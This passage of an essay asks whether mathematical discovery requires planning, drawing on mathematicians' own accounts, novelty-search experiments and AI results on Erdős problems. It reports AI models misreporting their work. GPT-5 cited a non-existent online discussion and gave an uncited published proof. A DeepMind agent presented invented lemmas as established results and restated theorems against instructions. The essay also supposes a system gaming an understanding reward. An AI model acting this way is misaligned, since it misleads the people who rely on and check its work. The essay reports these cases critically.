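3. That factor has the form 4 − 2/*n*, with *n* = 2(2*k* − 1)². So multiplying the first side by *c*(*n*) and the second by *c*(*n* − 1) makes them equal.

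For *k* = 3, this gives 20 × 70 × *c*(50) = 6 × 924 × *c*(49). Every larger *k* gives another equality, so there are infinitely many, and the answer to Erdős's question is no.

People then noticed that the problem resembled one from a 2012 test for choosing China's olympiad team. *China Team Selection Test 2012* (yunxiu and littletush, 2019) reproduces the test on a problem-solving forum. Its third problem asks for a proof that infinitely many pairs of finite sets, with no number in common, give products of central binomial coefficients whose ratio is 2012. One forum member thought it too easy. Feng and colleagues call the two problems essentially identical, although Erdős's ratio is 1. The Chinese version needs one more step. Since *c*(1) · *c*(5) · *c*(252) / *c*(251) = 2012, multiplying this equation by the equalities above, with *k* large enough to avoid repeats, gives infinitely many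 examples.

Related results had also appeared in research. Yang, Togbé and Wu (2013), in *Diophantine equations involving normalized binomial mid-coefficients*, found infinitely many equal products for a rescaled version of the same numbers. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 397* records an earlier construction by the mathematician Noam Elkies, though it was unclear whether that construction yields infinitely many solutions.

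The coincidence shows that "open" describes what people know about a problem's history and indicates little about its difficulty. Problem 397 had a precise statement and a solution that students could be expected to find within hours. The Chinese test gave away that such a solution existed and that the answer was no, and Somani's model lacked only this information. Solving the problem is therefore evidence of competition skill, and evidence that competition skill is enough for some open problems.

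It is also a poor test of whether a model can form new plans, because the solution could have been in the model's training data. Feng and colleagues searched Aletheia's reasoning logs and found no sign that it had taken the answer directly from the literature, but they could not rule out that it had learned the answer in training.

### Four grades of task

The grades below depend on how much of the setter's work someone has already done.

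| Grade | What the solver receives | What the solver must add | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition problem | A precise question, a guarantee that known methods suffice, and a grading scheme | A solution within hours | The Chinese problem of 2012 |
| Lemma from current research | A precise question that an expert has already answered | A proof, usually with specialist knowledge | The ten *First Proof* questions |
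| Famous open conjecture | A precise question and a record of partial results and failures | Whether it is true, and often new methods | The Riemann hypothesis before November 2026 |
| New question or theory | Existing mathematics, with no fixed target | The question, the definitions and a reason to care about them | Thurston's approach to three-dimensional shapes |

Abouzaid and colleagues built a test from ten questions that arose in their own research. For each question, one author had a proof of roughly five pages or less that had never appeared online. One question asks whether every network contains a fairly large set of points whose links to one another are, in a precise sense, a small part of the whole. In a later round, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, the best model got six or seven of ten questions basically right. Most of the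 original questions came from lemmas in larger works, and Abouzaid and colleagues say that identifying such lemmas as crucial steps takes significant effort. A model that is given a lemma to prove therefore skips much of the planning. One question does leave some of it to the solver, who must "state and prove" a result that the question only partly specifies.

There is no guarantee that anyone can solve a famous conjecture, but generations of mathematicians have already decided that it matters and stated it precisely. In those respects it is closer to a competition problem than to a new theory. Obscure open problems can't be assigned to any of the grades until someone solves them, as with Problem 397, which turned out to belong with competition problems.

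*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes theory building as at least as important as problem solving. In *AI for Mathematics*, Ju and Dong (2026) observe that systems that use an automatic score to improve constructions can find specific mathematical objects but do not formulate the concepts behind a general theory.

The grades do not measure difficulty. A useful definition may take an afternoon, and a conjecture may stay open for a century. Jiang and colleagues similarly regard benchmark results and open research claims as different achievements rather than successive levels of one ability. An AI system that proves a famous conjecture may therefore still be unable to choose a good question.

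## Do mathematicians plan their way to discoveries?

If research requires planning over outcomes, mathematicians should be able to describe that planning. Several leading mathematicians have written about how they work. Some reason back from a theorem they want to prove, and others explore a subject because it interests them. In a few accounts, the decisive idea simply arrives, or the goal changes along the way. The most famous account is by Henri Poincaré, a French mathematician of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. In *L'Invention Mathématique*, he argued that psychologists should study mathematical creation because it is the activity in which the mind seems to take least from the outside world. This also makes mathematics a test of the consequentialism claim.

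### Working back from the theorem

George Pólya's *How to Solve It* (1945), a handbook for students, recommends backward chaining and traces it to Pappus, a Greek geometer of the fourth century. In one of Pólya's examples, someone must bring exactly six quarts of water from a river with an unmarked nine-quart pail and an unmarked four-quart pail. The solver starts from the result:

1. The large pail must end up holding six quarts. It would if someone filled it and poured off exactly three.
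2. Pouring off exactly three is possible if the small pail already holds one quart, because it then has room for three more.
3. To get one quart, fill the large pail and empty four quarts from it twice.

Carrying out these steps in reverse order solves the problem. The solver picks each step because it would make a later one possible, which is planning in the full sense. But the two-pail puzzle has few possible moves, and Pólya was giving advice rather than describing how a discovery was made.

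Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem followed the same pattern on a much larger scale. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that the theorem would follow from part of the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture, which connects two apparently unrelated kinds of mathematical object. Wiles then worked for about seven years to prove that part. He could plan backwards from Fermat's theorem only because other mathematicians had already proposed the conjecture, which dates from the 1950s, without intending it as a route to the theorem.

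Daniel Litt said in an interview with Epoch AI that he often starts with a straightforward idea of how a proof should go, meets roadblocks, and finds a way around them. This is close to Soares's picture of a system that meets each obstacle and turns back towards its target. The way around may be a lemma that the solver doesn't know. Litt says that realising such a lemma could exist, finding it, and proving it are all very reasoning-intensive. A lemma is often harder to find than to prove, and planning should be most visible in finding it, because the solver has to judge that a statement would help before knowing whether it is true.

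Litt also looks for the smallest example that his existing techniques can't handle. He develops new techniques to work it out, then sees how far they extend. He chooses the example for what it will teach him, much as a scientist chooses an experiment.

### Exploring first

Other accounts begin before there is a theorem to prove. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the American geometer and Fields medallist William Thurston criticised the popular picture in which mathematicians take axioms and a list of questions and look for a deductive path between them. This picture doesn't explain where the questions come from. He thought mathematicians succeed when they help people understand mathematics and think about it more clearly.

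Thurston's best-known work began as exploration without a target and became a deliberate pursuit once he had a conjecture. Starting as an undergraduate, he spent several years building up an intuition for certain three-dimensional shapes, with a stock of examples and constructions, before he conjectured that all three-dimensional shapes have a particular kind of geometric structure. The idea went against thirty years of trends in the field, and other specialists needed time to see what it meant and why it mattered. Two or three years later he proved it for a large class of shapes, and then spent much more effort looking for errors.

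Thurston was also defending himself. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used his work as an example in an article criticizing speculative mathematics, and *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that readers often forget this. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn answered that a mathematician of such extraordinary power should be very careful about using his own experience to judge what others need.

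*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) takes Thurston to mean that much of mathematics is top-down, starting from a gut feeling about whether something is true. A mathematician who is confident of a statement can then take it as a goal and work back from it.

Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt much of algebraic geometry in the 1950s and 1960s, preferred building theories to attacking problems directly. In his memoir *Récoltes et Semailles*, he contrasts opening a nut with a hammer and chisel with soaking it until the shell is soft enough to open by hand. He also compares his method to a rising sea that slowly covers resistant ground. Even this approach involves some planning, because a person who soaks a nut expects it to open. Grothendieck's theory also had a target, the Weil conjectures, which concern the number of solutions to equations in finite number systems. His former student Pierre Deligne proved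 the last of them in the 1970s, using Grothendieck's tools but not the route Grothendieck had intended.

Timothy Gowers, a British Fields medallist, discussed this difference in *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* (2000). Some mathematicians mainly want to understand mathematics so that they can solve problems, whereas others, the theory builders, solve problems so that they can understand mathematics. Gowers described this as a difference in priorities, since most people do some of both. Both groups have goals, so the difference doesn't separate planners from non-planners, but the theory builders' goal is harder to state and to check. Litt belongs with the theory builders, since he sees a theorem as a benchmark that shows he has understood something.

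Litt also gives the clearest examples of exploration without a target. Sometimes he has a new technique and looks for problems it might solve. Some of the projects he is proudest of began when he noticed something striking in the literature and worked out its consequences. When mathematicians meet a new kind of object, he says, they try to "make friends with it" by playing with examples and special cases. They may hope that something useful will come of this, but they don't choose what to try next with a particular result in mind.

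### Ideas that arrive and goals that move

Poincaré's most famous discovery does not seem to fit either pattern. He had been working on a new class of functions, but had stopped thinking about them during a geological excursion. As he stepped onto a bus, he saw that they were connected with non-Euclidean geometry. *An information-theoretic foreshadowing of mathematicians' sudden insights* (Tabatabaeian, O'bi and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage in which he wrote that nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to have prepared the way. In another passage, which The Marginalian (2013) reprints, he describes working on a hard question without success, resting, and then working for another fruitless half hour before the decisive idea suddenly appears. Poincaré took this suddenness as a sign of long unconscious work.

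Jacques Hadamard, another French mathematician, developed this into a sequence of four stages in his book on the psychology of mathematical invention: conscious preparation, incubation away from the problem, the sudden idea, and conscious work to check the idea and state it precisely. The first and last stages can involve as much planning as Pólya recommends, but the middle two are not under conscious control. Hadamard credited Poincaré's lecture on the subject with inspiring the book, so it is not independent support for Poincaré.

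Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, a philosophical dialogue set in a classroom, describes a different departure from planning, in which the goal changes. The class is trying to prove that every solid with flat faces satisfies *V* − *E* + *F* = 2, where *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Then a student proposes a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Lakatos preferred examining the proof to declaring that the hollow cube isn't a solid. The proof removes one face and flattens the rest onto a plane. Nobody can flatten the hollow cube this way, so the class restricts the theorem to solids that can be flattened and ends up with a new definition.

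Whether Lakatos's story involves planning depends on how broadly we describe the goal. A planner trying only to prove the original statement would have to stop at the hollow cube, but one looking for the nearest true and interesting statement could do what the class does. The dialogue is also a simplified reconstruction, since the real argument over the formula took many mathematicians more than a century.

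### Searching without a goal

The strongest general case against goal-driven discovery comes from computer science. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that a measure of progress towards an ambitious goal often points the wrong way. In a Chinese finger trap, for example, pulling your fingers apart is the most direct way to try to free them, but you have to push them together first. Lehman and Stanley call such problems deceptive. Their alternative, novelty search, rewards a system only for doing something it hasn't done before:

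1. Create a population of small neural networks, each of which controls a simulated robot.
2. Run every robot and record its behaviour, such as the place where it stops.
3. Give each robot *x* a novelty score, ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ dist(*x*, μᵢ). Here μ₁ to μₖ are the *k* most similar behaviours among the current robots and an archive of earlier ones, and dist measures how much two behaviours differ.
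4. Add any sufficiently novel behaviour to the archive.
5. Copy the networks with the highest scores, make random changes that sometimes add new connections, and repeat until a robot happens to reach the goal.

If *k* is 3 and the most similar behaviours are at distances 1, 2 and 3, the score is 2. As more robots stop in the same area, these distances shrink and so does the reward for stopping there.

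Lehman and Stanley tested the method in simulated mazes with dead ends close to the exit. They ran three versions of the program that differed only in how they scored the robots. One rewarded robots for stopping near the exit, measured in a straight line. Another rewarded them for stopping where no robot had stopped before, and the third gave them random scores. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the exit.

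| Maze | Searching by goal | Searching by novelty | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Not run |

In the medium maze, novelty search also needed about a third as many attempts on average as rewarding robots for getting close to the exit (18,274 against 56,334). In the hard maze, robots had to move well away from the exit before they could reach it, so rewarding closeness was no better than giving random scores.

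Stanley and Lehman have since applied the argument to human invention. Stanley's workshop slides describe an attempt to evolve a picture of a skull by rewarding pictures for resembling it. The results were terrible even after 30,000 generations. People had reached the skull by choosing intermediate pictures that did not look like skulls but interested them for other reasons. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman add that jazz and blues led to rock and roll, though nobody had set out to invent it. The Taniyama–Shimura conjecture is a similar example from mathematics. However, these examples all come from successful searches, and nobody has counted the people who followed their interests and found nothing of value.

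### What the maze leaves open

The goal-driven program in this experiment rewarded robots for being close to the exit and never predicted where a move would lead, so it was not planning. A planner with a map would trace the route back from the exit and accept that its first moves led away from the exit. Someone who pushes their fingers together in the finger trap because they expect it to loosen is also planning. The experiment therefore counts against judging progress by closeness to the goal. Mathematicians can rarely do that anyway, because there is no obvious way to measure how far an unfinished proof is from a finished one.

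The goal also influenced novelty search in two ways. The program checked whether each robot had reached the exit so that it could stop when one did, and the researchers chose which differences between behaviours would count. They recorded where each robot stopped, which is sensible when the task is to reach a place. When they recorded only the distance from the exit, robots in quite different parts of the maze could count as the same, and novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

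The result for the maze without its outer walls matters most for mathematics. Robots could do something new by wandering off into empty space, without learning anything about the maze, and novelty search was not significantly better than searching by goal. In mathematics, too, anyone can produce new true statements forever by adding larger and larger numbers, so a mathematician who explores needs some sense of which new results are worth having. In the skull example, people's interest provided that sense.

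The hard maze is still relevant to whether an outcome pump that people can redirect has to be a planner. Someone could give novelty search a new target just by changing the stopping test. It reached the exit in 39 of 40 runs from random starting populations, without predicting that result or selecting for it. But it did so only when walls limited how many different things a robot could do, whereas Soares's argument is about large worlds full of surprises.

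Novelty search may be a better model of the whole profession than of one mathematician. Litt thinks great theories depend on many ordinary mathematicians working through examples and noticing patterns, which others later turn into definitions. Thurston suspected mathematicians would prove more theorems if they spread out more evenly across the subject. They follow fads instead, because most want colleagues who share their excitement.

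### What introspection misses

Poincaré could report only what he was conscious of, so his account cannot show that his idea arrived without a search. *Insights into conscious cognitive information processing* (2024) describes a continuing debate about whether insight comes from people consciously monitoring their progress and changing course when the usual methods fail, or from an unconscious process that drops mistaken assumptions and regroups the parts of the problem. The paper also casts doubt on the romantic stories about great discoverers.

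Tabatabaeian and colleagues looked for evidence that doesn't depend on memory. They filmed six mathematicians working alone at blackboards for about four hours in total, and noted each time one of them said something like "aha". They also recorded every shift of attention from one piece of writing or drawing to another, and scored how surprising it was as −log₂ *P*, where *P* is the probability of the shift given the previous minute's behaviour. A shift with a probability of 0.44 scores about 1.2, and one with 0.11 scores about 3.2.

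The average was 1.07 at most times but rose to 1.23 just before an insight, and the increase began more than two minutes before the insight. One mathematician repeatedly looked from a line she had drawn to a list of numbers beside it. Then, about thirty seconds before an insight, she looked from the line to a triangle on the other side of the board. Ideas that seem to come from nowhere may therefore begin with visible changes in behavior.

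But the study doesn't show whether the mathematicians were planning. They may have deliberately stopped pursuing one idea and started looking for others, or frustration may have made them less attached to the first idea. Also, the problems came from the Putnam, a competition for American and Canadian undergraduates, so the study provides little evidence about incubation that lasts for weeks.

Poincaré described the unconscious work as something like a search with a filter. In a passage that The Marginalian (2012) reprints, he says that sterile combinations of ideas never reach the inventor's mind, and he compares the inventor to an examiner who questions only candidates who have passed an earlier examination. He thought that a sense of beauty filtered the combinations, and that the unconscious worked mainly on ideas that earlier conscious effort had picked out as promising.

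On this account, following beauty and pursuing a goal are less different than they seem. If years of experience have taught a mathematician to find fruitful ideas beautiful, then the sense of beauty is a learned prediction of what will be useful, much like the output of the network that evaluates positions in AlphaZero. Litt similarly suspects that the mystical side of doing mathematics may just be the many ideas one has absorbed, compressed into a usable form, though he doubts that his introspection is good enough to tell. It is equally possible that mathematicians find symmetry or brevity beautiful, and that their sense of beauty is useful only because short, symmetrical ideas often work.

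### Seven years on one theorem

A day of aimless exploration can still be part of a plan. Wiles compared research to entering a dark mansion and stumbling over the furniture for months before finding the light switch, then doing the same in the next room. Yet he was exploring because he wanted to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. After he announced a proof in 1993, reviewers found a gap, and he spent about a year repairing it with the help of his former student Richard Taylor. Over seven years, Wiles kept working toward one goal despite setbacks, which Soares says a system must do to succeed at a long task.

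Litt's longest project, by contrast, depended on a theorem that did not exist when he began. He heard about the problem in a talk in 2016, tried it without success, and kept it in the back of his mind until he solved it in 2024. Other mathematicians published the theorem in 2023. Litt says it is not clear that he would even have recognised its relevance if he had thought about the problem alone for a hundred years. He had a goal for eight years, but he could not have planned to use a theorem that nobody had yet proved. For much of that time his goal seems to have worked like the stopping test in novelty search, letting him recognise a solution when other work made one possible.

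Almost any career can look goal-directed over a long enough timescale, so a useful test of planning is what would have made the mathematician drop a line of work. Wiles was planning by this test, because he would presumably have abandoned a technique once he was sure it could not help with Fermat's Last Theorem. The young Thurston was mostly exploring, since before he had his conjecture he had no such reason to give up a shape that interested him.

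### From human minds to other minds

A complete record of how people make discoveries would still show only one way to make them, and some human planning may be a response to human limits. Thurston says that mathematicians break proofs into intermediate results so that they don't have to hold too much logic in their heads at once. A system with a larger working memory might need fewer intermediate results. Similarly, Litt points out that a person with limited knowledge has to discover a lemma that a language model may already have memorised. Proving the same theorem can therefore take a person much more planning than it takes a machine.

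A machine also can't easily learn how to plan research from published mathematics. Thurston observes that mathematicians emphasize formal logic more in their writing than in their thinking, and Litt says that a paper only compresses or hints at its author's intuitions. Finished proofs leave out most of the failed attempts and changes of direction, so a model trained on them may have to develop its own way of finding proofs, which could involve more or less planning than the human way.

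Litt's assessments of AI show how hard it is to draw conclusions about AI from how people think. In a comment quoted by Willison (2025), he listed long-term planning among the likely obstacles to AI doing high-quality mathematical research on its own. In *Daniel Litt*, Li and Litt (2026) call some later results impressive, including an AI's autonomous solution of an Erdős problem about distances between points. In their view, the models are good at long calculations, at putting familiar methods together and at checking huge numbers of possibilities, but remain weak at intuition, at developing new theories and at working out which questions to ask. AI may have since learned to plan, or it may have searched more widely to solve problems that a person would need long-term planning to solve.

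Human mathematicians also have goals that a machine need not share. Thurston says they want appreciation, status and credit for theorems, and that this affects what they work on. These goals are about the world outside the problem, and goals of that kind are the ones that matter for safety. But they come from working in a competitive profession, not from the mathematics.

The aim of understanding is harder to separate from the outside world. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) agree with Thurston that the purpose of mathematics is to expand human knowledge and understanding, not just to produce theorems. A system rewarded for making people understand would have to predict how its explanations affect them, and could earn reward by making them think they understand when they don't.

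## What did the AI work on Erdős problems show?

The Erdős problems give more direct evidence of how a machine finds a proof than human accounts of discovery do, because since late 2025 companies and hobbyists have run AI systems on hundreds of them and published many of the results. Some results were old proofs that the systems had located, and others were new. The first widely publicised claim presented old proofs as new.

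### The dispute of October 2025

In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing Thomas Bloom's list of Erdős problems and thought problem 339 looked too easy to be open. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, he would once have searched Google until he found a solution, but this time he gave the problem to ChatGPT, which pointed him to one.

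Problem 339 concerns sets of whole numbers for which every large enough number is a sum of at most *r* members. The question is whether the sums of exactly *r* different members must make up a non-vanishing share of all whole numbers. Erdős and Ronald Graham posed it in a 100-page paper with roughly 700 citations, and a person would have needed a very long time to check which of the citing papers dealt with it.

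Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, described the find in a post on 12 October. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) quotes the post, in which he called the company's GPT-5 Pro model "superhuman at literature search". He wrote that it had "solved" problem 339, putting the word in quotation marks, by finding that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently joined OpenAI, then looked for more cases. Sellke announced that GPT-5 had dealt with ten problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven others.

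Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, turned this into a much larger claim. He wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades. Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", since GPT-5 had found papers that he hadn't known about. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil deleted his post, and The Decoder reports that the researchers admitted their mistake. It adds that Bubeck knew what the model had contributed but still used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions".

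### What GPT-5 had found

The fuller account in Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, shows that the model sometimes did more than find existing answers online. Some critics understated its work, including Olson (2025), who wrote in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had simply scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them.

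Sawhney and Sellke gave GPT-5 every problem that the site listed as open, each as a link or a screenshot. They told it to search the internet for a solution or partial progress even though the problem was listed as open. Software ran many queries in parallel and used GPT-5 again to filter the answers. The search turned up published solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial results on ten others. At the end of that month the site still listed 685 problems as open, so the search had settled only a small share of the list. GPT-5 also produced a new idea about problem 848, and Sawhney and Sellke solved the problem by combining that idea with suggestions from three commenters on Bloom's site.

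Locating a proof could require some mathematics. For a partial answer to problem 750, GPT-5 found a 1982 paper about networks. In the networks that the paper constructs, any *m* points include at least (1 − ε)*m* that can be split into two groups with no links inside either group. Erdős had asked for a single large group without links. GPT-5 observed, unprompted, that the larger of the two groups is big enough, which is an easy step but one that no search engine would have supplied. If *m* is 100 and ε is 0.1, the two groups contain at least 90 points between them, so one has at least 45.

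The same collection includes a case in which the model reproduced a published proof without citing its source. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 about a problem on error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. It gave several false arguments, one of which relied on an online discussion that never took place. When they challenged it, it produced an elegant and correct proof of half the answer. They later learned that Noga Alon, a mathematician at Princeton, had published exactly the same proof nearly three years before. GPT-5 Pro then found Alon's paper in response to a new query. A proof given without a citation is therefore weak evidence that the model worked it out.

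### From problem 333 to problem 1196

The next claims came mostly from hobbyists. In December 2025, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, began giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that early on Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof for problem 333, which concerns sums of sets of whole numbers. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own before any human. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question himself in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

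By 4 January 2026, Barreto and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others. Aristotle, a proof-writing system from the start-up Harmonic, verified the proof's logic, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, regarded it as a milestone and wrote that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously" after some feedback on a first attempt. He also noted that people on the site had reconstructed the intended question, and that the literature contained similar results with similar proofs.

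Barreto, who co-wrote DeepMind's study of 700 Erdős problems, has been just as cautious. In that study, Feng and colleagues report his view that the solution closely follows earlier human arguments. It appears to draw on work by the number theorist Carl Pomerance. Liu likewise calls the problem minor and says it was solved with known methods.

Problem 1196 asks how large, in a suitable sense, a primitive set can be. A primitive set is a collection of whole numbers in which none divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. According to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), people had worked on the question for 60 years, starting from Erdős's own approach through probability. In spring 2026 Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the problem statement. The model took a different starting point and produced a proof less than a page long. Jared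 Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, called it a "Book Proof", after Erdős's idea of a book in which God keeps the most elegant proofs. Lichtman, Tao, Barreto, Price and others published a paper on the result in May.

A proof this short needs little organisation once its first idea is in place, so the hard part was choosing where to start. That choice could have come from trying many approaches and dropping the bad ones, or from recognising at once that a familiar tool would fit. Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about where flashes of insight come from and would probably have explained the choice differently, but the finished proof is consistent with both of their accounts.

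### DeepMind's 700 problems

Feng and colleagues followed the answers that Aletheia gave in early December 2025 through each stage of checking. Their study therefore shows how often the system failed, which individual successes don't show.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Open problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's verifier judged potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
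| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new solutions, full or partial | 4 |

For five of the other nine, Aletheia found a solution already in the literature, and for the other four it seems to have rediscovered a published proof. One of the rediscovered answers was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed unaware that they had solved an Erdős problem. Jiang and colleagues give an earlier count of five new and eight old. The number of new solutions was once as high as nine, and every reduction came from the discovery of older work, not from errors in the mathematics, so four is an upper limit on the number that were new.

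The result of 4 in 700, or 0.6%, is not an exact measure of Aletheia's ability to solve open problems. People never graded the 488 answers that failed the automatic check, and some of those may have been right. Some of the 700 problems may also be impossible to solve with existing methods.

Feng and colleagues judged that none of the four new solutions would make a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of student exercises. Problem 652 shows why. Take *n* points in the plane and count, for each one, how many different distances separate it from the others. Erdős asked whether the *k*-th smallest count must become an ever larger multiple of √*n* as *k* grows. Aletheia's argument that it must goes roughly like this:

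1. Take the *k* points with the smallest counts, and suppose that each has fewer than α√*n* different distances. Around each of these points, draw a circle for every distance. There are fewer than *k*α√*n* circles.
2. Every other point lies on *k* circles, one around each of the chosen points. Counting each time a point lies on a circle gives a total of about *kn*.
3. A theorem by János Pach and Micha Sharir says that for *n* points and *N* circles, this total cannot exceed a constant times *n*⁰·⁶*N*⁰·⁸ + *n* + *N*.
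4. Substituting *k*α√*n* for *N* shows that α must be at least a constant times the fourth root of *k*, which grows without limit.

Once someone thinks of drawing the circles, most of the proof follows from the known theorem. Aletheia misquoted the exponents in that theorem and cited a version that Feng and colleagues could not find, but the argument works with the correct exponents.

Problem 654 had an even simpler solution. Erdős asked whether a set of points with no four on a circle must contain one whose distances to the others are nearly all different. Aletheia answered no, using points at powers of 2 along one axis and powers of 3 along the other. Feng and colleagues remark that the simplicity of this example makes one wonder how carefully anyone had thought about the question.

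They considered only problem 1051 slightly non-trivial and of some wider interest. The problem is whether a certain infinite sum is irrational when the numbers in it grow fast enough. They found no earlier human argument that had directly inspired the solution, though it uses a classical technique. Five mathematicians disagreed about whether the first version was a proof. Four accepted a step that Aletheia had attributed to "standard comparison theorems", while the fifth considered it too loose.

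### Nine proofs in Lean

A second DeepMind team avoided such disagreements by having a computer check every step. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on the 353 open Erdős statements that people had already translated into Lean. It solved nine, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. The nine come from seven numbered problems, two of which had two parts each, and two of the nine are variants of the main question. The same agent proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. The 2.5% can't be compared directly with Aletheia's 0.6%, since the second team used a later model and a smaller set of problems.

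People still had to make sure that the Lean statements matched what Erdős had meant. For problem 125, the agent first proved something about the wrong kind of density. After the team corrected the statement, the agent solved the intended version too.

That problem also shows unusually clearly how the agent worked. Let *A* be the numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, and *B* the numbers that do so in base 4. The question is whether sums of a member of *A* and a member of *B* make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to *N*, however large *N* becomes. The answer is no, and a small case illustrates why. The powers 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256 are close together. No member of *A* lies between 121 and 243, and no member of *B* lies between 85 and 256. A sum is therefore either at most 121 + 85 = 206 or at least 243, so every number from 207 to 242 is missing. Similar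 gaps occur wherever a power of 3 is close to a power of 4, and because of their combined effect, the sums' share of the numbers up to *N* can become as small as you like.

The agent first guessed that the answer was no and broke the proof into four lemmas. It passed these to AlphaProof, an olympiad-level theorem prover that DeepMind had trained by reinforcement learning. AlphaProof proved three but failed on the last, which contained nearly all the difficulty. The agent wrote that this lemma was "too monolithic". It decided to show that some powers of 3 and 4 are close together, find the gaps at those sizes, and then deduce the original lemma. After a few more revisions, AlphaProof proved everything.

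Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the highest-rated unfinished proofs for a sample of the problems that the agent did not solve. Other language models had rated the proofs by comparing their plausibility, clarity and novelty. The agent had frequently put the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that only restated the theorem in slightly different words, despite explicit instructions not to do this. Several other unfinished proofs relied on lemmas that the agent had made up but presented as established results. The best scores had therefore gone to proofs that were hardly any closer to completion, much as the robots that stopped nearest the exit in Lehman and Stanley's maze were often in a dead end.

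### Which results bear on planning?

Locating a published proof provides almost no evidence about whether discovering a proof requires planning, because someone else has already discovered it. The search involves a goal and perhaps some adjustment, but in October 2025 Sawhney and Sellke supplied the goal and told GPT-5 what to do. The ten papers it retrieved are evidence that GPT-5 has broad knowledge and can recognise the same question in different vocabulary.

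Combining known theorems is more relevant to the question of planning. In problem 652, drawing circles is useful only because it allows Pach and Sharir's theorem to be applied, so a person might find the argument by working back from the theorem. A system that has read many similar arguments might also produce the circles by following a familiar pattern. Yudkowsky's imagined "shallow mind", with a wide memory and a deep search, could plausibly do either. Results of this kind therefore fit what both sides expected in 2021.

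The new idea in the solution to problem 1196 does not necessarily show that the model planned. Poincaré described an idea that came to him without conscious steps towards it. A long calculation can also take a great deal of planning even if it uses only familiar tools. A record of what the model tried before it found the right starting point for 1196 would help show whether it planned.

Problem 125 is less famous but better evidence, because there is a record of the agent's attempts. In response to a failure, the agent chose two new lemmas because they would make a third provable. This is backward chaining, as Pólya described it, and it is evidence against the view that AI systems prove new theorems entirely by pattern recognition. It also resembles the trial and error that one of Soares's commenters thought Yudkowsky regarded as long-term planning on a small scale. However, the agent considered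 only outcomes about the proof, and nothing in the record suggests that it pursued anything else. Yudkowsky had already accepted that a formal prover might pursue subgoals without being agentic.

The failures limit how much planning ability one should infer. When an agent replaces a theorem with a lemma that only restates it, the step looks like planning but makes the task no easier. An agent that could predict well which lemmas would be easier to prove would have rejected that step.

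### Why these problems suited AI

Erdős and Bloom had already done much of the work that makes research different from a competition. Erdős posed his questions across more than a thousand papers. Bloom collected them on one site and, where Erdős had been unclear, chose the most sensible version of the question. Other people translated hundreds of them into Lean. A company could then give the whole list to an AI system, and Quanta Magazine quotes Lichtman as saying that AI laboratories saw the site as a ready-made benchmark.

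Most of the Erdős problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done better than in other areas. Many can be stated briefly, with few definitions. Bloom told Physics World that, as far as he knew, AI had done nothing interesting in category theory, a much more abstract field.

Neglect also mattered. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that most Erdős problems are individual questions whose answers need not have wider consequences. A specialist who could solve one in an afternoon had little reason to try. Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems Aletheia solved were open because they were obscure rather than hard, and that the right expert could easily have settled nearly all of them. AI systems can try every question on such a list, including those that no specialist has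 thought worth the time.

This explanation fits problem 654 well but not problem 1196, on which mathematicians had spent real effort. It fits the unit distance problem even less well. That problem was one of Erdős's best-known questions, and an OpenAI model settled it in May 2026.

### What the counts leave out

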